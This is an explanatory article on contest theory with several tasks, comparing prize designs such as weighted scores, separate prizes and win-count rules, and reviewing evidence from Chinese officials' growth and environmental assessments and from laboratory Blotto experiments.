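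Players may also want a ban when efforts add, though not necessarily on the new activity. Hausken finds that both may prefer to exclude one activity even though each would use it in equilibrium. Suppose two equal counties compete for a prize of 10, every unit of effort costs 1, and the exponents are again 1 for growth and 1/2 for clean air. Each county's payoff is 2.75 with both activities, 2.5 with growth alone and 3.75 with clean air alone. Both would gain from a ban on growth because the ranking would respond less strongly to effort, so they would spend less. But each would want to break the ban, because if both kept to clean air, one county could add a unit of growth effort at a cost of 1 and raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65%, which is worth about 1.5.

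### What changes if one activity comes first?

Counties may finish work on one activity before they start on another. Arbatskaya and Mialon (2012), in *Dynamic Multi‐Activity Contests*, study players who choose long-run efforts, see their rivals' choices, and then choose short-run efforts. The two kinds of effort are still multiplied together. They find that players always spend less in this two-stage contest than when they choose all their efforts at once. An earlier version, *Dynamic Multiactivity Contests* (2010), compares the two-stage contest with one whose players cannot see each other's first-stage efforts, so the saving comes from seeing those efforts.

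In the earlier example, the prize is 1, the exponents are 1/2, and growth costs are 1 for A and 4 for B. Suppose the counties choose growth effort first and clean-air effort after seeing each other's growth effort. We calculated the figures below by working backwards from the second stage; they are not from Arbatskaya and Mialon's paper. The changes in growth effort are relative to a contest over growth alone.

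| Unit costs on clean air (A, B) | Change in growth effort, all at once | Change in growth effort, growth first | Total spending, all at once | Total spending, growth first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | +12.5% | +12.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | +4% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 1, 4 | −28% | −31% | 0.32 | 0.25 |

In the second stage, both counties spend more on clean air if the contest is close. The favourite therefore has an extra reason to work on growth early, since a larger lead reduces its later spending. The underdog has a reason to hold back, since catching up would raise its later spending. The contest becomes less even and total spending falls. In this calculation, the saving disappears when the two counties have equal overall chances, because a small lead then has almost no effect on later spending.

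The balance theorem no longer holds in the middle row. Clean air favours neither county, yet total effort on growth rises by 4% as A's chance of winning increases from 67% to 71%. A puts about 12% more effort into growth and B about 27% less. The total rises because effort costs A less per unit, so A adds more units than B cuts, although the counties' combined spending on growth falls.

If early and late efforts are added together, competitors may make no effort in the later stage. *Elimination contests with long-run efforts* (Sela, 2025) studies contests in which the winner of each stage leaves and the others carry their earlier effort forward. With two stages, competitors make no further effort in the second if effort is equally productive in both and the second prize is not too much larger than the first. If efforts are multiplied, a county that made no effort in the second stage would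 lose the benefit of all its effort in the first.

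## Is one prize for the combined record better than one prize per task?

If two counties are about equally strong overall, one prize for the combined record usually produces more effort than separate prizes with the same total cost. If one county is much stronger on every task, separate prizes can produce more. The answer also depends on whether the province judges the combined record by a weighted total score or by the number of tasks each county wins.

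This comparison keeps the number of tasks and the prize money fixed and changes only the rule for awarding the money. The earlier question about splitting a prize compared one task with several.

### A weighted total score

Under a noisy ranking, the province can multiply each county's result on task i by a weight ω_i, add up the weighted results and give a prize worth y to the county with the higher total. A's chance of winning is

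P_A = G(Σ_i ω_i·(e_iA − e_iB))

where G is the distribution of the difference between the two counties' weighted luck. An extra unit of effort on task i raises A's total score by ω_i. It therefore raises A's chance of winning by ω_i·g, where g is the density of the difference in luck at the current gap. The density is high when a near tie is likely. At the best plan, for every task,

y·ω_i·g = marginal cost of effort on task i

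Since y and g are the same for every task, the marginal costs are in the same ratio as the weights. The province can therefore use the weights to influence how competitors divide their effort, and the prize to set how much effort they make.

Franckx, D'Amato and Brose (2004), in *Multitask Rank Order Tournaments*, extend Lazear and Rosen's tournament in this way for two equal competitors. They find that the organiser should set each weight equal to the marginal cost of the effort it wants on that task. If luck is normal and independent between tasks, with a standard deviation of σ_i on task i, the winner must then receive

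y = 2√π·√(Σ_i ω_i²·σ_i²)

more than the loser.

For example, suppose the province wants each county to put 2 units of effort into growth and 1 into clean air. Costs are quadratic with a coefficient of 1, so the marginal cost and the weight are both 2 for growth and both 1 for clean air. If σ_i is 1 on both tasks, the prize must be 7.9.

If competitors are risk-neutral, both this scheme and a piece rate, which pays each county for its own measured results, can produce the efforts that maximise the organiser's benefit minus the cost of effort. If the counties are risk-averse and nothing affects both, Franckx and colleagues show that a piece rate is always better, because the ranking exposes them to more risk. In their formulas, the cost of that risk is π times as high under the ranking as under the piece rate.

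Rankings have an advantage when luck affects both counties alike, as in a national recession, because common luck cancels out of the comparison. In the example, the ranking becomes better once the variance of common luck on each task is 2.1 times that of a county's own luck. If common luck on growth and clean air always moves together, this threshold falls to 1.2 times, because a piece rate then exposes a county to both shocks. By contrast, Franckx and colleagues give the example of sunglasses and umbrellas. The weather pushes their sales in opposite directions, so a salesperson paid by results is already partly insured.

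### How much more separate prizes cost

Czerny and Jost (2014), in *Reward (only) the superprofessor*, ask whether a university should give separate awards to the best teacher and the best researcher, or a single award for the best combined performance. In their basic model, two equal, risk-neutral competitors work on two tasks, and each competitor's cost depends on their total effort across both. Czerny and Jost calculate a "prize multiplier", which is how many times as much money the separate awards need to produce the same efforts as the single award.

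For n tasks with equal luck, the multiplier is

n × (density of the difference in total luck at zero) / (density of the difference in luck on one task at zero)

The factor n appears because the organiser must fund n prizes. The ratio of densities is below one because total luck varies more than luck on a single task, which makes a near tie less likely. With independent normal shocks, good luck on one task often offsets bad luck on another, so the standard deviation of total luck is only √n times as large. The multiplier is therefore n/√n = √n, so separate awards cost 41% more than a single combined prize when there are two tasks and twice as much when there are four.

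This result depends on luck partly cancelling out across tasks, but not on how productive effort is or whether effort on one task also improves a competitor's own result on the other. If the correlation between a county's luck on two tasks is ρ, the multiplier is √(2/(1 + ρ)). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the extra cost from 41% to 15%, and perfect correlation removes it. The extra cost can also disappear if the distribution of luck has very heavy tails. If luck follows a Cauchy distribution, for example, adding n results multiplies the spread of luck by n, so the multiplier is 1.

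Czerny and Jost find that separate prizes may be better when luck affects one task more than the other, because the organiser can put more money on the task where luck matters less. However, their single prize gives both tasks equal weight. If the organiser can choose the weights, as in Franckx and colleagues' model, this advantage disappears.

This calculation combines the two models. It assumes equal, risk-neutral counties and normally distributed luck, with enough luck for an equilibrium in which each county chooses definite efforts. Separate prizes that produce marginal costs of ω_i must add up to 2√π·Σ_i ω_i·σ_i. A single prize for the weighted score need only be 2√π·√(Σ_i ω_i²·σ_i²), which is never larger. In the example above, the separate prizes would total 10.6 and the single prize would be 7.9.

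Czerny and Jost also give one competitor a head start of a on each task. The head starts add up in the combined score, so a near tie becomes much less likely. With standard normal shocks on two tasks, the multiplier is

√2·exp(−a²/4)

Separate prizes produce more effort than one combined prize for the same money once the stronger competitor's average lead on each task, a, exceeds 1.18 standard deviations of a competitor's luck on one task. At that point the stronger competitor wins each task about 80% of the time.

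A combined award can also help when only one competitor can do a task. In another of Czerny and Jost's cases, one competitor cannot do a task, and the organiser can measure results on that task without error. The other competitor would win a separate prize for the task with almost no effort, but would have a reason to work on it under a combined award.

A single prize for the combined record can be better even under exact ranking, where luck plays no role. According to Shandong University's summary (2025) of *Design tools for all-pay contests*, the best scoring rule in this setting always beats the best set of separate prizes if the organiser values good results on one task more when results on the others are good too. A suitable scoring rule pushes competitors towards the mix of results the organiser wants, and it can favour the weaker competitor, which also puts pressure on the stronger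 one.

### When one county's work harms the other's results

In *Multi prizes for multi tasks*, Tang and Xu (2017) argue for a separate prize for each task when work on one task affects a rival's result on another. One of their examples is a refinery that promotes local growth but damages the neighbouring district's environment.

Suppose each unit of effort on growth raises a county's own growth result by 1 and changes its neighbour's clean-air result by x, where x is negative if the effect is harmful. The province wants to maximise the sum of all results minus the cost of effort, so it wants each county to work on growth until the marginal cost is 1 + x. But if a single prize goes to the county with the higher unweighted total, an extra unit of growth effort changes the county's lead over its neighbour by 1 − x, so harming the neighbour helps the county win.

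For instance, let x be −0.3, let a unit of clean-air effort raise the clean-air result by 1, and let costs be quadratic with a coefficient of 1. The best efforts are 0.7 on growth and 1 on clean air. A single prize large enough to produce 1 unit of clean-air effort would also produce 1.3 units of growth effort.

Separate prizes solve the problem in Tang and Xu's model. If luck is the same on both tasks, the growth prize should be 1 + 2x times the clean-air prize, or 40% of it in the example. The clean-air ranking still rewards a county for polluting its neighbour, but the smaller growth prize offsets this. If x is below −0.5, the growth prize has to be negative, so the winner pays a penalty.

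Tang and Xu conclude that no single prize can achieve the best efforts when such effects exist, but they consider only an unweighted total. If the province gives growth a weight of 0.4 and clean air a weight of 1, a single prize also leads to efforts of 0.7 and 1. If luck is independent and normally distributed, separate prizes would cost 30% more than the single prize. The effect on the neighbour is therefore a reason to reward the two tasks differently, which a province can do with either design.

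### A prize for winning enough tasks

To use a total score, the province must measure every result and decide how much clean air is worth a given amount of growth. If it counts wins instead, it only needs to know which county did better on each task.

Clark and Konrad (2005), in *Contests with multi-tasking*, study two equal competitors in a contest over n tasks. Each task follows the share rule, each unit of effort costs 1, and a competitor receives a prize of y if it wins at least w tasks. Both competitors can receive a prize if w is no more than half of n, and it is possible that neither does if w is more than a bare majority.

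Winning a particular task affects the prize only if the county wins exactly w − 1 of the others. When the counties are equal, this happens with probability C(n−1, w−1)/2^(n−1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Another unit of effort raises the chance of winning the task at a rate of 1/(4e), so each county's effort on each task is

e = y·C(n−1, w−1)/2^(n+1)

The table applies the formula to a prize of 1.

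| Wins needed | Effort per task, each county | Total effort, each county | Each county's chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 50% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.094 | 0.469 | 50% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.068 | 0.547 | 64% |

The rule "4 of 7" is missing because it has no equilibrium in which each county chooses a definite effort. The formula would give a total effort of 0.547 per county, but each county would win the prize of 1 only half the time, so it would do better to withdraw. If a county needs four wins out of eight tasks, the same effort is worthwhile because both counties can win a prize. The province then pays out 1.27 prizes on average instead of one.

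The abstract of the journal version of *Contests with Multi-tasking* (2007) reports a tendency towards small contests with few tasks. That result holds for an organiser that wants the most effort on each task, since effort per task is highest when there is only one. For total effort, the working paper instead recommends the largest possible number of tasks among the designs that have an equilibrium of this kind.

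An organiser can also keep the prize unless one competitor wins every task. Suppose two equal counties compete in two tasks, and the province offers a prize of 2 to a county that wins both. One county wins both half the time, so the prize costs 1 on average. By Clark and Konrad's formula, each county puts 0.25 into each task, for a combined effort of 1. Separate prizes of 0.5 per task would also cost 1 in total but produce a combined effort of 0.5.

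Lu, Shen and Wang (2024), in *Performance Bundling in Multi-dimensional Competitions*, find that such a grand prize is useful only if the two players are similar enough, and that separate contests are best otherwise. Under the grand prize, a win on growth is worth something only to a county that also wins on clean air, and the weaker county is less likely to do that. The weaker county therefore has less reason to work than the stronger one, which makes the contest less even.

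### The gain from one more win

Fan and colleagues provide a general way to compare rules that divide a prize by number of wins. Two counties, A and B, compete on n tasks. Each unit of effort costs A c_A and B c_B on every task, where c_A is no higher than c_B. Each task follows the Tullock rule with discriminatory power r, and luck is independent between tasks. The prize money is 1, and a county that wins w tasks receives v(w). The two counties' shares must add up to 1, and an extra win never reduces a county's share.

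Equal separate prizes fit this description, since a county that wins w of the n tasks gets w/n of the total prize. Majority rule gives the whole prize to the county with more wins and splits it equally if they tie. With only two tasks, the two rules are identical. If the whole prize has to go to the counties and each wins one task, any rule that treats them alike must give each half. The rule for counting wins therefore makes no difference in the growth and clean-air example under that condition.

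With more tasks, the rules differ in what another win is worth. Let p be A's chance of winning a task. The expected gain from one more win is

D = Σ_w Pr(A wins w of the other n − 1 tasks) × [v(w + 1) − v(w)]

where w runs from 0 to n − 1. Whatever A gains by winning a task, B loses, so D is the same for both counties. D takes the place of the prize in the usual first-order condition, so county k's effort on each task is

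e_k = r·p·(1 − p)·D/c_k

As with separate prizes, the counties spend the same amount on each task, and A's chance of winning a task is

p = c_B^r/(c_A^r + c_B^r)

This chance does not depend on the prize rule. The rule affects only D, and total effort is proportional to D, so the organiser maximises total effort by making one more win worth as much as possible on average.

These formulas assume that each county divides its effort equally among the tasks. Fan and colleagues prove that an equal split is best when r is at most 1. If a county's efforts on two tasks differ, replacing both with their average keeps its total effort the same, raises its chance of winning both tasks, and lowers its chance of losing both.

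### Three tasks

Suppose there are three tasks and r is 1/2. When A considers winning one more task, it wins neither of the other two with probability (1 − p)², exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), and both with probability p².

- **Majority rule** pays nothing for the first win, the whole prize for the second and nothing more for the third. D is 2p(1 − p).
- **Equal separate prizes** pay 1/3 for each win. D is 1/3.
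- **A split unless one county wins all three** pays half the prize for the first win, nothing more for the second and the other half for the third. D is (p² + (1 − p)²)/2, or 1/2 − p(1 − p).

If both counties have a unit cost of 1, p is 1/2 and D is 0.5 under majority rule. Each county exerts 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1875 units of effort, compared with 0.125 under separate prizes and 0.094 under the split rule. Majority rule produces the most effort because, for any given task, half the time each county wins one of the other two, and that task then decides the whole prize.

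The next table keeps A's unit cost at 1 and gives the total effort of both counties on all three tasks.

| B's unit cost | A's chance of winning each task | Majority rule | Equal separate prizes | Split unless one county wins all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| 81 | 90% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.056 |

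The order reverses when 2p(1 − p) falls to 1/3, at p = 0.79, where B's unit cost is about 14 times A's. Beyond this point, A is likely to win a majority whatever happens on any one task, so majority rule gives neither county much reason to work. The split rule still rewards A for completing a clean sweep and B for preventing one.

Equal separate prizes are never the best of the three in this table. They are equivalent to using majority rule one third of the time and the split rule two thirds of the time, so the total effort they produce is always between the totals for the other two.

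The rules also divide the money differently. When A wins each task 80% of the time, it expects 90% of the prize under majority rule, 80% under separate prizes and 75% under the split rule. A more even division goes with more effort here, as in the balance theorem for shared prizes. But when two counties are equally strong, all three rules divide the money evenly on average, and total effort still differs by a factor of two across the rules.

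The reversal point also applies to Zhang's cost function. If each task has its own quadratic cost and follows the share rule, the change of units described earlier gives an effective r of 1/2. The ratio of 14 then refers to the counties' cost coefficients. Effort varies with the square root of D, so the rules differ less. For two equal counties, majority rule produces 22% more effort than separate prizes, instead of 50%.

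### How much luck the formulas need

The formulas describe an equilibrium only if neither county would rather withdraw. Fan and colleagues prove that, whatever the costs and whatever rule of this kind the organiser chooses, there is exactly one equilibrium and it is in definite efforts if

r ≤ 1/⌈n/2⌉

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half the number of tasks, rounded up. The limit is 1 for two tasks, 1/2 for three or four, and 1/4 for seven. The example with three tasks is exactly at its limit.

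To see where the limit comes from, suppose B is very weak and wins each of three tasks with small probability q. Under majority rule B needs two wins, which happens with probability about 3q². By the effort formula, it would spend about 6r·q². If r is above 1/2, this is more than B expects to win, so B would withdraw. A would then ease off and B would return, so no pair of fixed effort levels is stable.

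An equilibrium exists for every rule and every difference in costs if r is within the limit, but some rules still have one at higher r, when luck matters less. With equal separate prizes, for instance, r can be as high as 1, as in a single contest.

Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*, extend the analysis to all values of r up to 1. They prove that the equilibrium is unique with up to six tasks, and with any number of tasks under majority rule. With up to five tasks, the higher-cost competitor may randomise but the lower-cost one does not. With seven or more tasks, both randomise under majority rule if luck matters little enough.

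The choice of r considerably changes the comparison between the prize rules. Under the share rule (r = 1), with three tasks and majority rule, the counties cannot both choose definite efforts once B's unit cost is more than 1.55 times A's. When B's cost is twice A's, in equilibrium B competes on all three tasks 77% of the time and otherwise stays out. The next table gives expected total effort under the share rule, again with a unit cost of 1 for A. The figures are calculated for this example.

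| B's unit cost | Majority rule | Equal separate prizes | Split unless one county wins all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.235 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.200 | 0.204 |

Separate prizes now produce more effort than majority rule once B's cost is about 2.7 times A's, compared with 14 times when r is 1/2. The more surely effort decides each task, the smaller the cost difference needed for separate prizes to do better than majority rule. When B's cost is between about 2.7 and 3.7 times A's, separate prizes also produce more effort than the split rule.

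### The best rule for counting wins

Fan and colleagues find that a majority rule with a tie margin produces the most total effort for any number of tasks within the limit on r. Under this rule, a county that wins at least T tasks takes the whole prize, and the two counties split it equally if neither wins that many. Majority rule and the three-task split rule are both of this type. Chile's former system for electing two legislators per district was similar. The leading list won both seats only if it had more than twice as many votes as the runner-up, and otherwise the top two lists won one each.

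D averages the rewards for an extra win, weighted by how likely each one is to matter. A rule that treats the counties alike must give the same reward for A's fifth win out of seven as for B's. Since the shares add up to 1, A's third win must earn that reward too. The organiser therefore finds T by looking for the pair of mirror-image positions that A is most likely to be in, and puts half the prize on each. If the middle position is the most likely, the whole prize goes there, which is ordinary majority rule. T never falls as A becomes stronger.

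An organiser that can name the weaker county may do better, because it can put the whole prize at the most likely position. A then receives the whole prize if it wins at least ⌊np⌋ + 1 tasks, where ⌊np⌋ is np rounded down, and otherwise B does. In effect, B starts with some wins. The general guarantee of a single equilibrium in definite efforts now requires more luck, with r at most 1/n. The hardest case is a rule that gives B the prize only if it wins every task.

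With three tasks, r = 1/3 and B's unit cost 64 times A's, A again wins each task 80% of the time. The best rule that names the counties gives A the prize only if A wins all three tasks, which happens 51% of the time. D is then 0.64, compared with 0.34 under the split rule, so total effort is 88% higher.

However, treating the counties alike often doesn't reduce total effort. Fan and colleagues show that if the number of tasks is odd and r is at most 1/n, ordinary majority rule is best even for an organiser that could favour B, as long as B's cost is at most 7.4 times A's. The loss from equal treatment grows with the difference in costs but never reaches half of total effort. In their example with seven tasks and r = 1/7, the loss is 28% when B's cost is about 76 times A's, at which point A wins each task 65% of the time.

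### Counties with different strengths

In Fan and colleagues' model, the stronger county is stronger by the same proportion on every task, so neither county has a comparative advantage. In Zhang's model, the counties are good at different tasks, which strengthens the case for majority rule.

For example, suppose the province ranks the counties on growth, clean air and schools, with linear costs and r = 1/2. A's unit costs are 1, 4 and 1, and B's are 4, 1 and 1. A wins growth two times in three, B wins clean air two times in three, and each wins schools half the time. The first-order conditions are the same as before, except that the gain from a win now differs between tasks. Under majority rule, a win on growth decides the prize if the counties split clean air and schools. Because schools are even, this happens half the time, however strong B is on clean air, so the gain from winning growth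 is 1/2. The gain is also 1/2 for clean air, and it is 5/9 for schools.

Separate prizes would make a win worth only 1/3 on each task. Total effort is therefore 0.278 under majority rule, 58% more than the 0.176 under separate prizes. When B's cost was four times A's on every task, the difference was 33%. If the counties' opposite strengths become more extreme, with unit costs of 1 and 81 instead of 1 and 4, a win under majority rule is still worth 1/2 on growth and clean air, but its value on schools rises to 0.82.

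## What does the evidence show?

When Chinese governments added environmental goals to officials' assessments, the environment usually improved and economic growth, the old goal, usually slowed. Zhang's county study suggests the opposite, but it mainly measures what happened after provinces sorted counties into groups, not after they added a task. In laboratory experiments, players' winnings come close to the equilibrium predictions, but the experimenters gave players fixed budgets and made no task costlier than another.

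### Zhang's county estimates

Zhang follows 1,795 Chinese counties from 2001 to 2021. In Zhang's account, provinces first ranked counties mainly on GDP, then ranked them within groups, and from 2018 ranked them on several criteria, including ecology. Each province made these changes at its own pace. The provinces classed 483 counties as economic and 390 as ecological, and left the other 922 in neither group.

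Zhang reasons that if new tasks encourage specialisation, then after classification GDP should rise in economic counties and pollution should fall in ecological ones. Zhang tests this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. The difference between the two changes measures the policy's effect, provided that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy.

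In the simplest estimate, log GDP is 0.070 higher in economic counties after classification, a difference of about 7%. Zhang then estimates an immediate jump and a steady yearly gain separately. The jump is 0.015, too small to distinguish from chance, and the yearly gain is 0.006. When Zhang matches economic counties with similar counties outside the group, the pattern reverses, with a jump of 0.085 and no significant yearly gain.

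Another method estimates the effect separately for each year and allows for the provinces' different classification dates. The table shows the results relative to the year before classification, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Time | Log GDP, economic counties | Log fine-particle pollution, ecological counties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | 0.010 (−0.009 to 0.029) | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) |
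| 3 years before | 0.009 (−0.006 to 0.025) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.03) |
| 2 years before | 0.009 (−0.002 to 0.020) | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) |
| Year of classification | 0.018 (0.006 to 0.030) | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) |
| 1 year after | 0.025 (0.010 to 0.041) | −0.07 (−0.08 to −0.06) |
| 2 years after | 0.017 (−0.007 to 0.042) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.02) |
| 3 years after | 0.010 (−0.021 to 0.040) | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.03) |
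| 4 years after | 0.020 (−0.007 to 0.048) | −0.06 (−0.08 to −0.03) |

The effect on GDP is about 2% in the first two years and is no longer significant after that.

The pollution results are mixed. In the simplest estimate, fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) falls by about 2% in ecological counties, but the result is only weakly significant. Once Zhang adds a yearly trend, pollution rises by about 4% and then falls by 0.6% a year, so it would take six years to return to its starting level. Zhang attributes the delay to the time needed to upgrade factories and build infrastructure. This explanation does not fit the yearly estimates well, because the largest fall came one year after classification and had disappeared a year later.

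Zhang also checks whether national environmental policies introduced around 2013 could explain the results. After Zhang allows for these policies, the estimated fall in log PM2.5 is 0.002, with a standard error of 0.006. Zhang marks this as highly significant, but the estimate is only a third of its standard error, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

### What the estimates can show

Provinces did not choose the economic counties at random. According to documents that Zhang tabulates, Anhui's 2012 scheme grouped counties by planned role, industrial base and assessment results over the previous three years. Zhang accepts that economic counties may already have had stronger economies. The method removes constant differences between counties, but not differences in how fast they were already changing. The GDP estimates for the years before classification are small and insignificant, so there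 is little sign of such a difference in GDP. For pollution, the gap two years before classification is about as large as any of the later effects, so the two groups were not moving in parallel.

Other policies also affected the groups differently. The Diplomat (2023) reports that in 2014 the central government told provinces to reduce or remove the weight of GDP when appraising officials in poor counties. Poor counties account for 14% of the observations in Zhang's economic group and 29% of the rest. If officials in poor counties then focused less on growth, the economic group would have pulled ahead of the rest even if its officials worked no harder. Zhang lets poor counties follow their own trend in some estimates, which deals with part of this problem.

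Timing is a more basic problem. Zhang writes that county assessment truly moved from one task to several in 2018, and 11 of the 14 provinces listed as making this change did so in 2019 or later. But 321 of the 412 economic counties in the yearly estimates have a result for the fourth year after classification. Since the data end in 2021, provinces must have classified those counties by 2017. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from classification under the older system, when GDP growth was still the main goal.

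Classification also differed from the model, which assumes that it gives economic counties a new task and that every county competes for every prize. Some provinces gave certain counties a new task and took away the old one. Beijing Review (2014) reported that Fujian announced in August 2014 that it would judge 34 counties and cities on farming and ecological protection instead of GDP growth. Hainan went further in 2018, when it began to assess 12 regions on their own local priorities and dropped GDP growth, according to Caixin Global's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* (2018).

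Anhui's scheme looks more like a shared prize than a separate prize for each task. The province combined indicators into an index and rewarded several leading counties in each group. It already used 12 indicators in 2003, and by 2012 it used 30, some of them environmental. Promotions may also have depended on more than growth. Wu and Cao (2021) found that, between 2001 and 2014, county party secretaries who reduced air pollution were more likely to be promoted. So the contest may have involved more than one task even in the years that Zhang treats as a contest on GDP alone.

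Difference-in-differences also needs a comparison group that the policy doesn't affect, but counties in the same province are rivals, so a change for one affects the others. If a new task draws one county away from growth, its rivals may put more effort into growth even as the province's total growth effort falls, as in the earlier example with ten counties. A researcher who compared the rivals with that county would find a large gain in growth effort, even though the total had fallen.

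Finally, GDP and pollution are outcomes, and Zhang acknowledges that effort is unobservable. Reported GDP may also be wrong. In a thesis on Chinese counties, Nian compares counties with and without independent survey teams, before and after a 2009 reform, and finds that the reform significantly reduced manipulation of growth figures. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* finds that political rivals in Chinese cities encourage each other to exaggerate, and that exaggeration peaks in the last year of a leader's first term. A more intense contest over GDP could therefore raise reported growth without any more work on the economy. Zhang's pollution data are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from a research group at Dalhousie University, not from the counties.

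One of Zhang's tests bears more directly on how counties divide their effort, comparing ecological and economic counties with unclassified ones. GDP in ecological counties was not significantly different, but PM2.5 in economic counties was about 1.7% higher. Zhang interprets this as counties moving effort towards the task where they had a comparative advantage. But factories produce pollution as well as goods, so PM2.5 could have risen with production even if officials worked just as hard on clean air as before.

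### What happened to growth when officials gained another goal?

Other researchers have studied reforms that gave officials an environmental goal in addition to growth. In late 2005, China's central government made cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions the main criterion for assessing the mayors and party secretaries of prefectural cities, which rank above counties. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, use difference-in-differences and find that both emissions and GDP growth fell significantly. Leaders in areas with stricter pollution rules gave up some growth to meet their tougher emission targets.

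Lin, Sun and Zhao (2018) reach the same conclusion for water in *Environmental Protection for Bureaucratic Promotion*. From 2005, the central government added water-quality targets to the annual reviews of provincial governors. It began with 25 points along rivers in the Huai basin and added 47 more river points in 2008. Chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, fell by about 7.5% at the assessed points, and ammonia by about 6.5%. Pollutants that the reviews left out did not fall. Annual growth in the affected counties was about one percentage point lower, compared with an average of 15%.

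Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the prospect of promotion partly explains both the improvement in water quality and the loss of growth. Both were larger where the governor would still be under 65, and so eligible for promotion, at the end of the term. Before the reviews began, growth had followed similar paths in the assessed counties and the others. However, if factories moved from assessed counties to their neighbours, comparing the two groups would overstate how much growth the country lost.

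Slower growth does not prove that officials worked less on growth. A mayor who closes a polluting factory reduces GDP even without moving any staff away from economic work, so effort on one task can harm results on the other. The studies can show that growth slowed, but they cannot separate this direct harm from a shift in effort.

*Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to observing the shift itself. Chinese cities had to have acceptable air on a minimum number of days each year, for example 250. Since cities published air quality every day, officials knew exactly when they had met the target or could no longer meet it. The paper compares air quality just before and after those dates, using daily data from 2015 to 2019.

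Air quality worsened significantly once a city had met its target early. The city gained nothing from further clean days, while growth continued to improve its leaders' chances of promotion. When a city could no longer meet its target, air quality improved. Officials still had a reason to work on it, because a larger shortfall made punishment more likely. In cities under more pressure to grow, air quality worsened more after success and improved less after failure. Emissions from individual firms followed a similar pattern.

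This matches the condition for dividing effort, which predicts that when the return on one task falls, effort moves to the other. However, it is not evidence about a contest on clean air, because a city had to reach a fixed number of days, not beat its rivals.

*Target-setting, political incentives, and the tricky trade-off between economic development* (2022) provides some contrary evidence from Chinese cities between 2001 and 2010. It reports that economic development and environmental performance tend to shift from competing with each other to supporting each other once officials are also evaluated on the environment. This could happen if some work served both goals, as in the earlier model where effort on growth also counted towards clean air. But the study relates economic targets to pollution, so it does not show that officials worked harder on growth.

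Two studies look at counties where governments reduced or removed the role of GDP in targets or assessments. Zeng and Bao (2024), in *Moving beyond gross domestic product*, use data from 2009 to 2018 and find that PM2.5 fell by 6.6% on average in counties that moved away from GDP-centred targets. Feng Litao and Zou Wenjin, in a 2025 paper published by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, study the removal of GDP from the assessment of 552 county-level units. Grain production rose, especially in areas where farming and ecology had priority, but economic growth was somewhat lower. These results show that officials respond to what they are assessed on. They don't show how a new task affects effort on an old task that keeps its prize, because the reforms weakened or removed the prize for GDP.

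### Do officials work harder where they have an advantage?

In the county model, a lower cost on a task leads to more effort there, all else equal. To test this in the field, researchers need a measure of each official's strengths that does not depend on the results they want to explain. Past experience is one possible measure.

Fang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Environmentally-Inclined Politicians and Local Environmental Performance*, study Chinese city leaders who had worked in environmental jobs. Listed firms in their cities emitted less sulphur dioxide, and the cities' economic performance was no worse. If that experience makes environmental work easier for a leader, these results fit the model, in which the leader achieves more on the easier task and need not achieve less on the other.

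Leaders who chose environmental careers may also value clean air for its own sake, which would raise their effort without lowering its cost. The effect of experience was weaker in a leader's second term. If second-term leaders have less to gain from promotion, this suggests that career rewards mattered too, since the effect would not fade if it came only from a taste for clean air. The study cannot test the formulas for effort because nobody has measured these leaders' costs on each task, or their rivals' costs.

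### How people divide a budget in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the budgets and prizes and observe each player's choices. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, recruited 128 students at Purdue University to divide tokens among eight boxes. One player in each pair had 200 tokens and the other had 120. Every box was worth the same amount, and leftover tokens were worth nothing. Each student played 15 rounds under the share rule and 15 under exact ranking.

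In equilibrium under the share rule, each player splits their tokens equally across the boxes, with the stronger player putting 25 in each and the weaker player 15. Under exact ranking, the stronger player should put a random number between 0 and 50 in each box. The weaker player should leave each box empty with 40% probability and otherwise choose a random number from the same range.

| Share of boxes won | Share rule, equilibrium | Share rule, observed | Exact ranking, equilibrium | Exact ranking, observed |
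|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 62.5% | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| Weaker player | 37.5% | 36% | 30% | 29% |

The results in the table are very close to equilibrium, but they are a weak test of how well people divided their tokens, because very different splits can win almost as many boxes. Under the share rule, a stronger player who put 35 tokens in four boxes and 15 in the other four, against a rival who put 15 in each, would win 60% of the boxes instead of the 62.5% it would win with an even split. Under exact ranking, a stronger player who faces an equilibrium opponent wins 70% on average with any split that puts no more than 50 tokens in a box.

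The choices themselves were further from equilibrium. Under the share rule, the stronger players put exactly 25 tokens in a box 45% of the time in the first five rounds and 43% in the last five. The weaker players chose exactly 15 in 34% of cases in the first five rounds and 37% in the last five. Choices varied less with practice, but they still varied widely. Players also tended to put more tokens in the first four boxes, although all eight were equivalent.

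Under exact ranking, the main predicted patterns appeared. Weaker players often left some boxes empty, stronger players usually spread tokens over all of them, and only 0.5% of allocations were above 50. But both types chose very low and moderately high numbers more often than they should have, and their choices were too predictable from round to round.

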